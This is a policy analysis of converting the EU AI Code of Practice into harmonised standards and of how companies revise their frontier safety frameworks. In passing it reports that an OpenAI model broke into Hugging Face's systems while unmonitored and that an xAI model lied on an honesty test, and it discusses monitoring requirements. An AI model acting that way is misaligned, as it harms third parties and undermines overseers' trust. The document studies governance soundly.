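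CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes exceptional measures the standards bodies took in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in its enquiry, the bodies could publish it without a formal vote. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) adds that a new calendar set strict time limits for resolving comments.

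When the bodies skip the vote, they leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. JTC 21 is to start preparing that version as soon as the first is published. A standard made this way is also a stopgap. It can give companies a presumption of conformity before the committee has answered all the objections, and it will keep its legal force if the second version is late.

The first result was EN 18286, a standard on quality management. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October, 41 months after the original request. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it covers matters such as governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. The standard gives companies a recognised way to organise their work, but no method for measuring what a frontier model can do.

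The other standards are further behind. The risk management draft appeared in May 2026. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body, shows that the German enquiry ran until 11 November. That left seven weeks to meet the bodies' target of making the standards available by year-end. Legislators had already postponed the duties for high-risk systems but left those for general-purpose models in force.

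### No request for general-purpose models

The European Parliament reports that, as of October 2026, the European Commission had issued no request for standards on general-purpose models. The ten subjects the Commission lists, from data quality to human oversight, all concern high-risk systems. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission chose to test the Code first.

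Article 40(2) of the Act requires the Commission to request standards for general-purpose models "as applicable", which gives it some freedom over timing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, requires the Commission to make a further request "without undue delay", but only to help companies comply with the high-risk rules alongside other product laws.

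The Code will therefore probably last for years. If the Commission requested a standard in January 2027 and the work went at the pace of EN 18286, the Commission would cite the first standard in June 2030, when the Code would be almost five years old. The conversion could be faster because the committee could start from the Code's text. The UK's code on AI security became a European standard in about 11 months. At that pace, and if the Commission took three months to check the text, as it did with EN 18286, the citation would come in March 2028. The Code's first two-yearly review would take place before March 2028, and its second before June 2030.

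There is a good argument for waiting, because a clause gains legal force in a cited standard and it makes sense to learn first which clauses work. But companies may settle into their first interpretation of the Code and then present it to the committee as established practice. Before requesting a standard, the AI Office could reduce that risk by publishing a list of the clauses that have caused trouble.

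The procedure may change in the meantime. The Commission has proposed a new law on standardisation, partly because the existing one has adapted poorly to fast-moving technology. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software, and notes that it includes new transparency requirements.

### What three codes kept and lost

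Three voluntary codes have already gone through some form of conversion.

| Interim text | Later version | What stayed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK code for consumer devices (2018), 13 guidelines | European standard ETSI EN 303 645 (2020) | All 13 topics | Expanded to 33 requirements and 35 recommendations |
| The same code | UK regulations, in force since April 2024 | 3 of 13 topics | The other 10 stayed voluntary |
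| UK code on AI cyber security (2025), 13 principles | ETSI specification TS 104 223 (2025), then European standard EN 304 223 | All 13 principles | Little in the specification, which has the same number of provisions |
| EU disinformation code (2018), 15 commitments | Rewritten in 2022, code of conduct since 2025 | All five subject areas | Expanded to 44 commitments, from which platforms then withdrew selectively |

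The device code covered products such as internet-connected cameras and toys. ETSI turned it into a technical specification within four months and into a European standard by June 2020. Legislators adopted only the three guidelines that the government had prioritised, and reduced two of them to duties to publish information.

| Topic | Code of 2018 | European standard of 2020 | UK regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
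| Passwords | Unique, with no universal factory default | Unique to each device or chosen by the user | Much the same, with a ban on easily guessed patterns |
| Reported flaws | Publish a contact, and act on reports promptly | Publish a policy with timelines, and act on reports promptly | Publish a contact and say when people will get a reply |
| Software updates | Make devices updatable, issue updates promptly and publish how long support will last | The same duties in more detail, with exceptions for simple devices | Publish how long support will last |

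Under the regulations, a manufacturer can comply by announcing a very short support period. An inspector can check each of the three rules by examining a device or reading a website, but judging whether a company fixed a flaw promptly takes technical skill and is open to dispute. Lawmakers turning an AI code into a formal standard could likewise keep the rules that are easy to check. A duty to publish a safety framework is easy to put into law, as California has done, but a duty to draw out a model's full abilities is much harder to enforce and could easily stay voluntary.

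The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) was written to be turned into a formal standard. The government announced that it would submit the text to ETSI, and the code followed standards bodies' convention of using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. About three months later, ETSI published a specification with the same number of principles (13) and numbered provisions (72). The matching counts suggest that ETSI changed very little, though they don't prove that the wording is the same.

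ETSI turned the code into a specification quickly, partly because the code is general. Its principle on testing has six provisions, none of which specifies a particular test. Two are requirements that developers test what they release and that operators test before deployment. The other four are recommendations, including the use of independent security testers. Provisions this general will go out of date slowly, but they give an inspector little basis for judging a test too weak. The speed also meant that hardly anyone had used the code beforehand, so ETSI had almost no experience to draw on in correcting it.

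The disinformation code, by contrast, never became a technical standard. In 2018 several large online platforms agreed to 15 commitments, many of them vague, such as a promise not to discourage good-faith research into disinformation. The 2022 version has 44 commitments and 128 measures, which include platforms giving researchers data through automated tools. In February 2025 the Commission endorsed the code as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Since July 2025, auditors have had to check whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they signed.

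The code's text carried over when its legal status changed, but platforms dropped many of their commitments. Twitter had left in 2023, and Google withdrew from the commitments on fact-checking shortly before the conversion. Democracy Reporting International, a research organisation in Berlin, found that large platforms had signed up to about 31% fewer measures than in 2022. Political changes in the United States probably contributed, so the audits can't explain the whole drop. But platforms could choose which measures to sign up to, and when they made their final choice, they knew that auditors would check it.

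The AI Code limits this kind of choice because companies sign whole chapters. A harmonised standard requires no signatures, although a company can still decline to follow it and defend another method. Drafters should be wary of any intermediate step that gives the Code more legal weight and has companies sign it again clause by clause.

### A successor was ready, but the old standard stayed

The experience of machinery makers is a warning about deadlines. EN 954-1, a European standard from 1996, covered the controls that keep machines safe, such as the circuit that stops a press when someone opens its guard. It sorted these controls into five categories, mainly by their design. Category 3, for instance, required that a single fault not disable the safety function.

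EN 954-1's successor, EN ISO 13849-1, appeared in 2006 and also took account of how often components fail and how many faults the system detects automatically. Designers had to estimate the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. If that probability is 5 in 10 million and the machine runs for 4,000 hours a year, the control would be expected to fail dangerously once every 500 years on average. Under EN 954-1, a control with much less reliable parts could fall into the same category.

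Companies were supposed to have about three years to switch. Many machine builders found the calculations difficult and lacked failure data for their components, and many standards for particular machines still referred to the old categories. In December 2009, shortly before the deadline, the Commission extended the presumption of conformity for EN 954-1 to the end of 2011. Builders could therefore use the 1996 standard for about five years after its replacement appeared.

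The extension had a reasonable purpose, since a badly done calculation may be worse than a sound older design. But it rewarded companies that had waited and made the next deadline less credible. Halfway through the three years, the Commission could have asked how many companies had switched and which data they lacked. It could then have extended the old standard only for machines whose components had no published failure rates.

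### Choose a place for each clause

The main choice is between the standard and guidance from the AI Office. A standard gives companies more legal certainty, while guidance is easier to correct. A simple estimate helps with the choice. If a method works for *L* months and takes *R* months to replace after it fails, the share of time during which the official text contains a failed method is

*R* / (*L* + *R*)

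Suppose replacing an outdated method takes 24 months in a standard and 2 months in guidance. A cyber test that stays useful for 12 months would then be outdated 67% of the time in a standard and 14% of the time in guidance. A record-keeping rule that stays useful for ten years would be outdated 17% of the time in a standard and under 2% of the time in guidance. The cyber test therefore can't go into the standard, but the record-keeping rule can, because legal certainty is worth the small extra risk.

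| Clause in the Code or its guidance | Where to put it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Record the conditions and results of each test | Standard | Useful with any method and easy to check |
| Evaluations must be rigorous and reproducible | Standard, with the added property that a test can separate current models | An inspector can check these properties after the tests change |
| Particular tests, computing budgets and time limits | Guidance | New models make them outdated quickly |
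| Access and time for outside evaluators | The general duty in the standard, the levels and the 20-day example in guidance | The right amount depends on tools and on the length of tasks |
| The four named risks | Commission guidance or the Act | This is a political choice, and standards should not interpret the law |
| The July 2025 baseline for safe reference models | Neither | A standard would give legal protection to a comparison with very old models |

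Some clauses will have to be split. A requirement for "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation is too open-ended for the Commission's checklist, but a fixed computing budget would soon be too small. The standard could instead require evaluators to raise the budget until the score stops improving, or to report that it was still improving when they stopped. Another team could repeat that procedure to check the result, and the budget would increase as newer models need more.

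If methods stay in guidance, the AI Office could change them under pressure from companies without the public enquiry that a standard receives. Companies would also have no presumption of conformity for the part of the evaluation they may find hardest to defend. The Office can give them some certainty by stating how long it will accept each method.

### Avoid a gap between the two texts

Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code "until a harmonised standard is published". Read literally, this could cause two problems. First, providers might lose the right to rely on the Code before a standard for general-purpose models gives them a presumption of conformity, because the Commission may cite a standard months after its adoption. It cited EN 18286 three months after CEN and CENELEC adopted it. Second, a standard might cover only one duty, such as securing a model against theft, yet its publication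 could seem to end reliance on the Code for evaluations too.

A more sensible reading is that providers can rely on the Code for each duty until a standard can replace it for that duty. As a fallback, providers could present the Code's measures as another adequate means of compliance. The AI Office should confirm this in guidance before anyone publishes a standard.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus contains a useful model. Until the Commission cites AI standards under the machinery law, high-risk AI systems in machinery that follow the AI Act's standards are presumed to meet the machinery law's AI requirements. The arrangement depends on an event, so it leaves no gap if the new standards are late. However, it has no final date, and people who prefer the temporary arrangement have no reason to hurry. For the Code, the AI Office could combine an event with a fixed period:

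> For each duty, the AI Office will accept adherence to the Code until the Official Journal cites a harmonised standard covering that duty, and for 12 months afterwards. It will publish a report on companies' progress after six months. It may extend the period once, by up to six months, for named clauses that companies have shown they cannot yet follow. It will not accept a test that it has found to miss dangerous abilities.

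A company that releases a model every four months would have three releases to change over. It could follow both the interim code and the formal standard for the first release and find out where they conflict. The progress report would show which tools or data were missing while there was still time to supply them, which might have made the machinery makers' extension unnecessary.

The AI Office should also keep the two texts consistent. The UK government promised to update its AI security code to mirror the ETSI standard. The EU could do the same by replacing each converted clause in the Code with a reference to the standard, but the signatories would have to agree. Their agreement would be easiest to get at the Code's next revision, before anyone knows which companies the standard will suit.

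### Record why each clause is there

Future reviewers will need to know what evidence supported a clause, but the standards process makes this hard to find out. CEN and CENELEC don't share working documents with outsiders, and the Commission has argued that releasing preparatory material would harm the two bodies' commercial interests. DIN charges at least €173.40 for the draft standard on risk management, whereas the Code is free. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law, but the Commission doesn't apply that ruling to drafts or minutes.

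The UK code offers a partial solution by naming sources at the start of most principles. It lists seven for the principle on testing, including guidance from Google, Nvidia and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, but none for the principles on communicating with users and on disposing of models and data. These lists show where ideas came from, but not which provision each source supports or whether anyone tested the ideas.

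Every cited AI standard will already come with an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements, according to the European Commission. A public evidence file could use the same order and give a short entry for each clause. An entry for the rule on computing budgets might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Clause | Raise the computing budget until the score stops improving, or report that it was still improving |
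| Purpose | To avoid mistaking a small budget for a lack of ability |
| Evidence | The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, in which results were still improving at the largest budget |
| Limits of the evidence | Simulated networks only; no comparable result for biology or manipulation |
| Unresolved objection | Large budgets may be too expensive for small evaluators |
| Reconsider if | Larger budgets stop changing results, or better tools matter more |
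| Origin | Who proposed the clause, and whether they sell a related service |

The AI Office should start the file now, while the people who wrote the Code still remember their reasons. If a clause rests only on the drafters' judgement, the Office should note that in the entry. A committee could then give that clause a shorter review period or ask someone to test it before writing it into a standard.

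## Keep revision from weakening the requirement

Annexes, guidance and equivalence routes make it easier to replace an outdated evaluation, but also to drop one that has become inconvenient. This risk is a serious argument for fixed rules, even crude ones.

### The case for fixed rules

A safety duty often costs little when a company accepts it and a great deal when it applies. A promise to pause development if a model becomes too dangerous is free until a model does. By then the company has paid for the training, and its competitors may be close behind. If the company can rewrite the promise alone and considers only its own interests, it will keep the promise only while

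*D* < *P*

Here *D* is the cost of complying and *P* is what the company would lose by changing the text, such as the trust of customers and staff. Suppose each day of delay costs €5 million and a rewrite would cost €50 million in lost business. The company would then keep its promise for delays of less than 10 days. A two-month pause would cost about €300 million, so the company would rewrite the promise instead.

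Frequent revision also favours whoever can attend every review. A company with a product at stake can send lawyers to each one, while most of the people the rule protects don't know the reviews are happening.

Crude rules also make breaches easy to see. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short in the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risks. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, replaced some placeholder tasks that the policy had specified, left out some basic elicitation techniques, and didn't design the tests in one area to show the required safety buffer. Anthropic could list these shortfalls because the policy contained specific numbers and tasks. In October 2024 it extended the deadline to six months, stopped naming tests in advance and dropped the buffer,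 so three of the four would no longer be breaches. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and the three extra days did improve the tests, but the new text gives outsiders less to check.

### What companies did with their own frameworks

Company safety frameworks are a good test of this argument because each company can rewrite its own without outside agreement. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that all twelve published frameworks provided for updates, while eight set conditions for halting development and seven committed to drawing out a model's full abilities.

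The table shows the main changes two companies made to their evaluation and related commitments. The reasons come from the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

| Company and date | Change | Effect on the duty | Company's reason |
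|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Replaced tests named in advance with a duty to argue that a model is far enough from each danger threshold | Mixed | Fixed tests can miss new risks, and the best tests change often |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Doubled the longest interval between full assessments to six months | Looser | Frequent testing left too little time for thorough testing |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Dropped the 1% computing budget for elicitation and the sixfold buffer, and required testers to match likely attackers' efforts | Mixed | Fixed methods go out of date, and nobody could yet calculate the right buffer |
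| Anthropic, March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level before reaching it | Removed | Thresholds don't fall into neat levels |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Moved self-replication and long-range autonomy from tracked risks to a research list | Looser | The threat models were not mature enough |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Began to track AI self-improvement separately | Tighter | It is a distinct risk that needs its own tests |
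| Anthropic, February 2026 | Made its promise to hold back unsafe models depend partly on competitors | Looser | A lone pause could leave the least careful developers in the lead |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Added regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases | Tighter | To show its reasoning and open it to criticism |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Required monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations | Tighter | One model had breached another company's systems, and another might have reached a critical threshold |

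Anthropic's change of February 2026 is the best evidence for the critics. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. It still promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, or that all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and others keep going, has not yet arisen.

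The old promise may also have distorted the tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. That pressure is a good argument against attaching a severe consequence to a test that the company runs and interprets itself, but a much weaker one if someone else runs the test.

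GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* expresses concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, though, GovAI prefers a company that is honest about its constraints to one that leaves in place promises it won't fulfill.

Small edits to definitions can matter as much as a rewrite. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research. Under the new wording, a model doesn't cross the threshold if AI tools make progress much faster than it would be without them but other factors keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic explained that it wants to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, which has proved hard to define. But the policy guarantees outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past this threshold and the public version omits important information. Narrowing the threshold can therefore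 postpone the guaranteed review. Anthropic has sought reviews it wasn't required to get, including METR's, and the trust that helps oversee the company can now demand one.

OpenAI's framework had a stricter rule for models at its "Critical" level, which required the company to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in 2025 that the company hadn't said what those safeguards would be. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached that level for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that it had. OpenAI continued some Astra training under new security requirements and paused other work. It therefore decided which safeguards were adequate after it already had a model that needed them.

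The same episode also shows why a company may need to revise its rules quickly. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems, because it had underestimated the model. OpenAI imposed the new monitoring before it rewrote the framework, even though the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

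Fixing a requirement's wording isn't enough to keep it from being weakened either. In 2025 xAI ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. In 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for cyber risk without clearly meeting its own framework's standard for safeguards against misalignment. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Neither company had to change its text, because nobody outside the company could overrule its interpretation.

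The record supports the critics' suspicion of companies that revise their own duties, but it doesn't show that fixed rules would have worked better. The companies wrote the rules, interpreted them and judged their own compliance. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and rates voluntary company commitments weakest in institutional design, although the ratings are one person's judgement.

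Legal duties to follow a published framework help only if they cover the company's more detailed policy. Gallagher notes that Anthropic wrote a separate, much thinner framework to comply with California's SB 53. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise serves as both its framework under California law and the public summary the Code requires. A company can weaken its more detailed voluntary policy without changing the document it has to justify to the state.

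### The dispute over late changes to the Code

When the final version of the Code appeared in July 2025, a group of members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Michael McNamara and Axel Voss, alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute changes that removed public transparency provisions and weakened risk assessment and mitigation. They also objected that Parliament had no say in these changes, while most providers had reportedly received the full final draft. Their letter appears in Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

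Industry groups thought the Code still demanded too much. Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, called it overly prescriptive and said it went beyond the Act. De Champris acknowledged that the safety measures had become simpler, but thought some copyright provisions had worsened and companies had too little time to prepare. Marco Leto Barone of the Information Technology Industry Council wanted clear Commission guidelines on what the measures covered.

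Both complaints can be partly right, since a late edit can remove a protection and still leave companies unsure what they have to do. It is hard to tell whether the late edits weakened the code overall. For example, the final text allows more time between reassessments of safety frameworks but adds triggers for reassessment, so it could be stricter if the triggering events are common. A published comparison of the last two drafts, with a reason for each change, would have let outsiders check whether the code was weakened, and it would have helped companies prepare.

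### Rules that allow change in one direction

Legislators can let an agency revise a rule but forbid it to reduce protection. Since 1996, the US Safe Drinking Water Act, which also governs the arsenic limit, has required the EPA to review each limit at least every six years. Any revision must "maintain, or provide for greater, protection of the health of persons". Because this requirement is about health, the EPA could arguably raise a limit if new evidence showed that the higher level was just as safe.

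A dispute over PFAS, a family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals, has tested this provision. In April 2024 the EPA set limits of 4 parts per trillion each for two of them, PFOA and PFOS, and also set limits for three others and for certain mixtures. Water utilities and chemical companies sued. In May 2025, under a new administration, the EPA announced it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but rescind the rest.

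That September, the EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the limits it no longer wanted. It argued that it had skipped a step by proposing them at the same time as its preliminary decision to regulate those chemicals. Environmental groups objected that the agency was trying to get around the ban on weakening limits. The ban arguably doesn't cover a limit that a court strikes down as unlawful, because the agency hasn't revised it.

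The EPA also planned to give water systems until 2031 instead of 2029 to comply with the limits it was keeping, so some people would drink contaminated water for two more years. Drafters who want a one-way rule for an AI code should therefore make it cover deadlines, exemptions and withdrawals as well as thresholds.

Rules that can only be tightened have drawbacks even when they work. If NIH had been unable to relax its genetic engineering guidelines in 1979, biologists would have kept working under precautions that the evidence no longer supported. Officials who know they can never loosen a rule may also start with a weak one. The US Clean Water Act addresses part of this problem. It generally forbids weaker discharge permits but lists exceptions, such as for some kinds of new information. An AI code could do the same, as long as the company asking for an exception has to provide the evidence.

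Anthropic has similarly promised to "maintain or improve" its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, and says they will remain at least as robust even if the specifics change. But Anthropic itself judges whether a new protection is as good as the old one, and its board can amend the promise.

### When the new test measures something different

A one-way rule is easy to apply to arsenic, because a limit of 10 micrograms is stricter than a limit of 50. If the old AI evaluation is a set of biology questions and the new one is a long laboratory-planning task, reviewers have no common unit for comparing them, but they can compare which dangerous models each test would catch.

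Suppose experts have identified 100 harmless models and 20 dangerous ones. Ten of the dangerous models would mainly help novices, who lack knowledge, and the other ten would mainly help skilled groups, who lack time and staff.

| | Old questions | New task | Either test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught, of 10 that help novices | 9 | 6 | 9.6 |
| Caught, of 10 that help skilled groups | 3 | 8 | 8.6 |
| All dangerous models caught, of 20 | 12 | 14 | 18.2 |
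| Harmless models wrongly flagged, of 100 | 10 | 10 | 19 |

The new task catches two more dangerous models overall but three fewer of those that help novices. Whether it is "no less protective" depends on how much harm each kind of missed model would do. If missing a model that helps novices is *r* times as harmful as missing one that helps skilled groups, the new task is better when

5 > 3*r*

or when *r* is below about 1.67. Test scores can't supply *r*, so someone has to make a judgement about the threats. A code that says only "no less protective" leaves that judgement to whoever applies it.

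The last column gives the expected results if evaluators flag every model that either test catches, assuming the two tests make their mistakes independently. That assumption is probably wrong, because both tests may miss a well-hidden ability. Even in the worst case, the two tests together would still catch 17 dangerous models, 9 of the first kind and 8 of the second. Using both means running a second test and getting up to twice as many false alarms.

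The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced a similar problem in 1997, when it replaced its limit on average ozone levels over one hour with a limit on the eight-hour average. If the EPA relaxes an air quality standard, the Clean Air Act requires areas that haven't met it to keep equally strict controls. The EPA thought the new ozone standard was stricter, but it applied the same principle anyway and kept some of the old controls. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the agency had dropped too many of them. Similarly, when the AI Office can't compare two tests, it could let companies change the test but require them to keep any safeguards the old one had triggered until the new evidence showed that a model didn't need them.

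### Safeguards and their costs

Publishing the reasons for each revision is the easiest safeguard. Anthropic's change log made it possible to trace most of its revisions above, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target dates of old safety goals. It shows, for example, that in October 2026 the company finished a goal for testing its own safeguards, ahead of the January 2027 target. But Anthropic doesn't have to publish a new policy until the day it takes effect, which is too late for anyone to object. A notice period would fix this, but would delay new policies by a few weeks.

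Outside reviewers should examine changes to the rules as well as compliance with them. Anthropic commissions a roughly annual outside check on whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but the policy doesn't require an outsider to check whether a new version is weaker than the last. For a code, reviewers could judge this from a marked-up text and the supporting test results. This would take time from the few people qualified to do it, some of whom will work for companies that sell evaluations.

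Running the old and new tests side by side protects people only if the worse result counts. Otherwise a company can cite whichever test makes its model look safer. If the old test costs €50,000 per model, keeping it for three more releases costs €150,000, plus the cost of investigating false alarms. The overlap needs an end date, or companies will keep paying for a test that no longer catches anything the new one misses.

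The last safeguard is a minimum requirement that only the legislature can lower. Anthropic loosened its promise on the grounds that competitors might not match it. OpenAI similarly wrote in its framework that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (quoted in Fortune, 2025). A duty that binds every developer removes much of this excuse. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would include mandatory risk assessments and outside testing for frontier developers.

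In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act already sets a legal minimum, so the AI Office can't excuse a provider from evaluating its models by revising the Code. But the article includes little detail on how good an evaluation must be. Legislators could add the few duties that would also suit a formal standard, such as keeping test records and giving independent evaluators access. Even a legal minimum depends on legislators' willingness to uphold it, and they have already postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

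Between the floor and the details, drafters can make it slower to loosen a requirement than to tighten it:

> A change is a loosening if it could allow a provider to release a model without further testing or safeguards that the previous text would have required. The AI Office will publish its reasons for a loosening, along with an independent review, at least 60 days before the change takes effect. If it is unclear whether a change is a loosening, the AI Office will treat it as one. Other changes may take effect after a shorter notice period.

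Companies would probably object that they need as much time to prepare for a stricter test as the public needs to examine a weaker one. The AI Office could address this by letting a company finish an evaluation it has already begun. The Office could also adopt the clause for its own guidance without waiting for the signatories.
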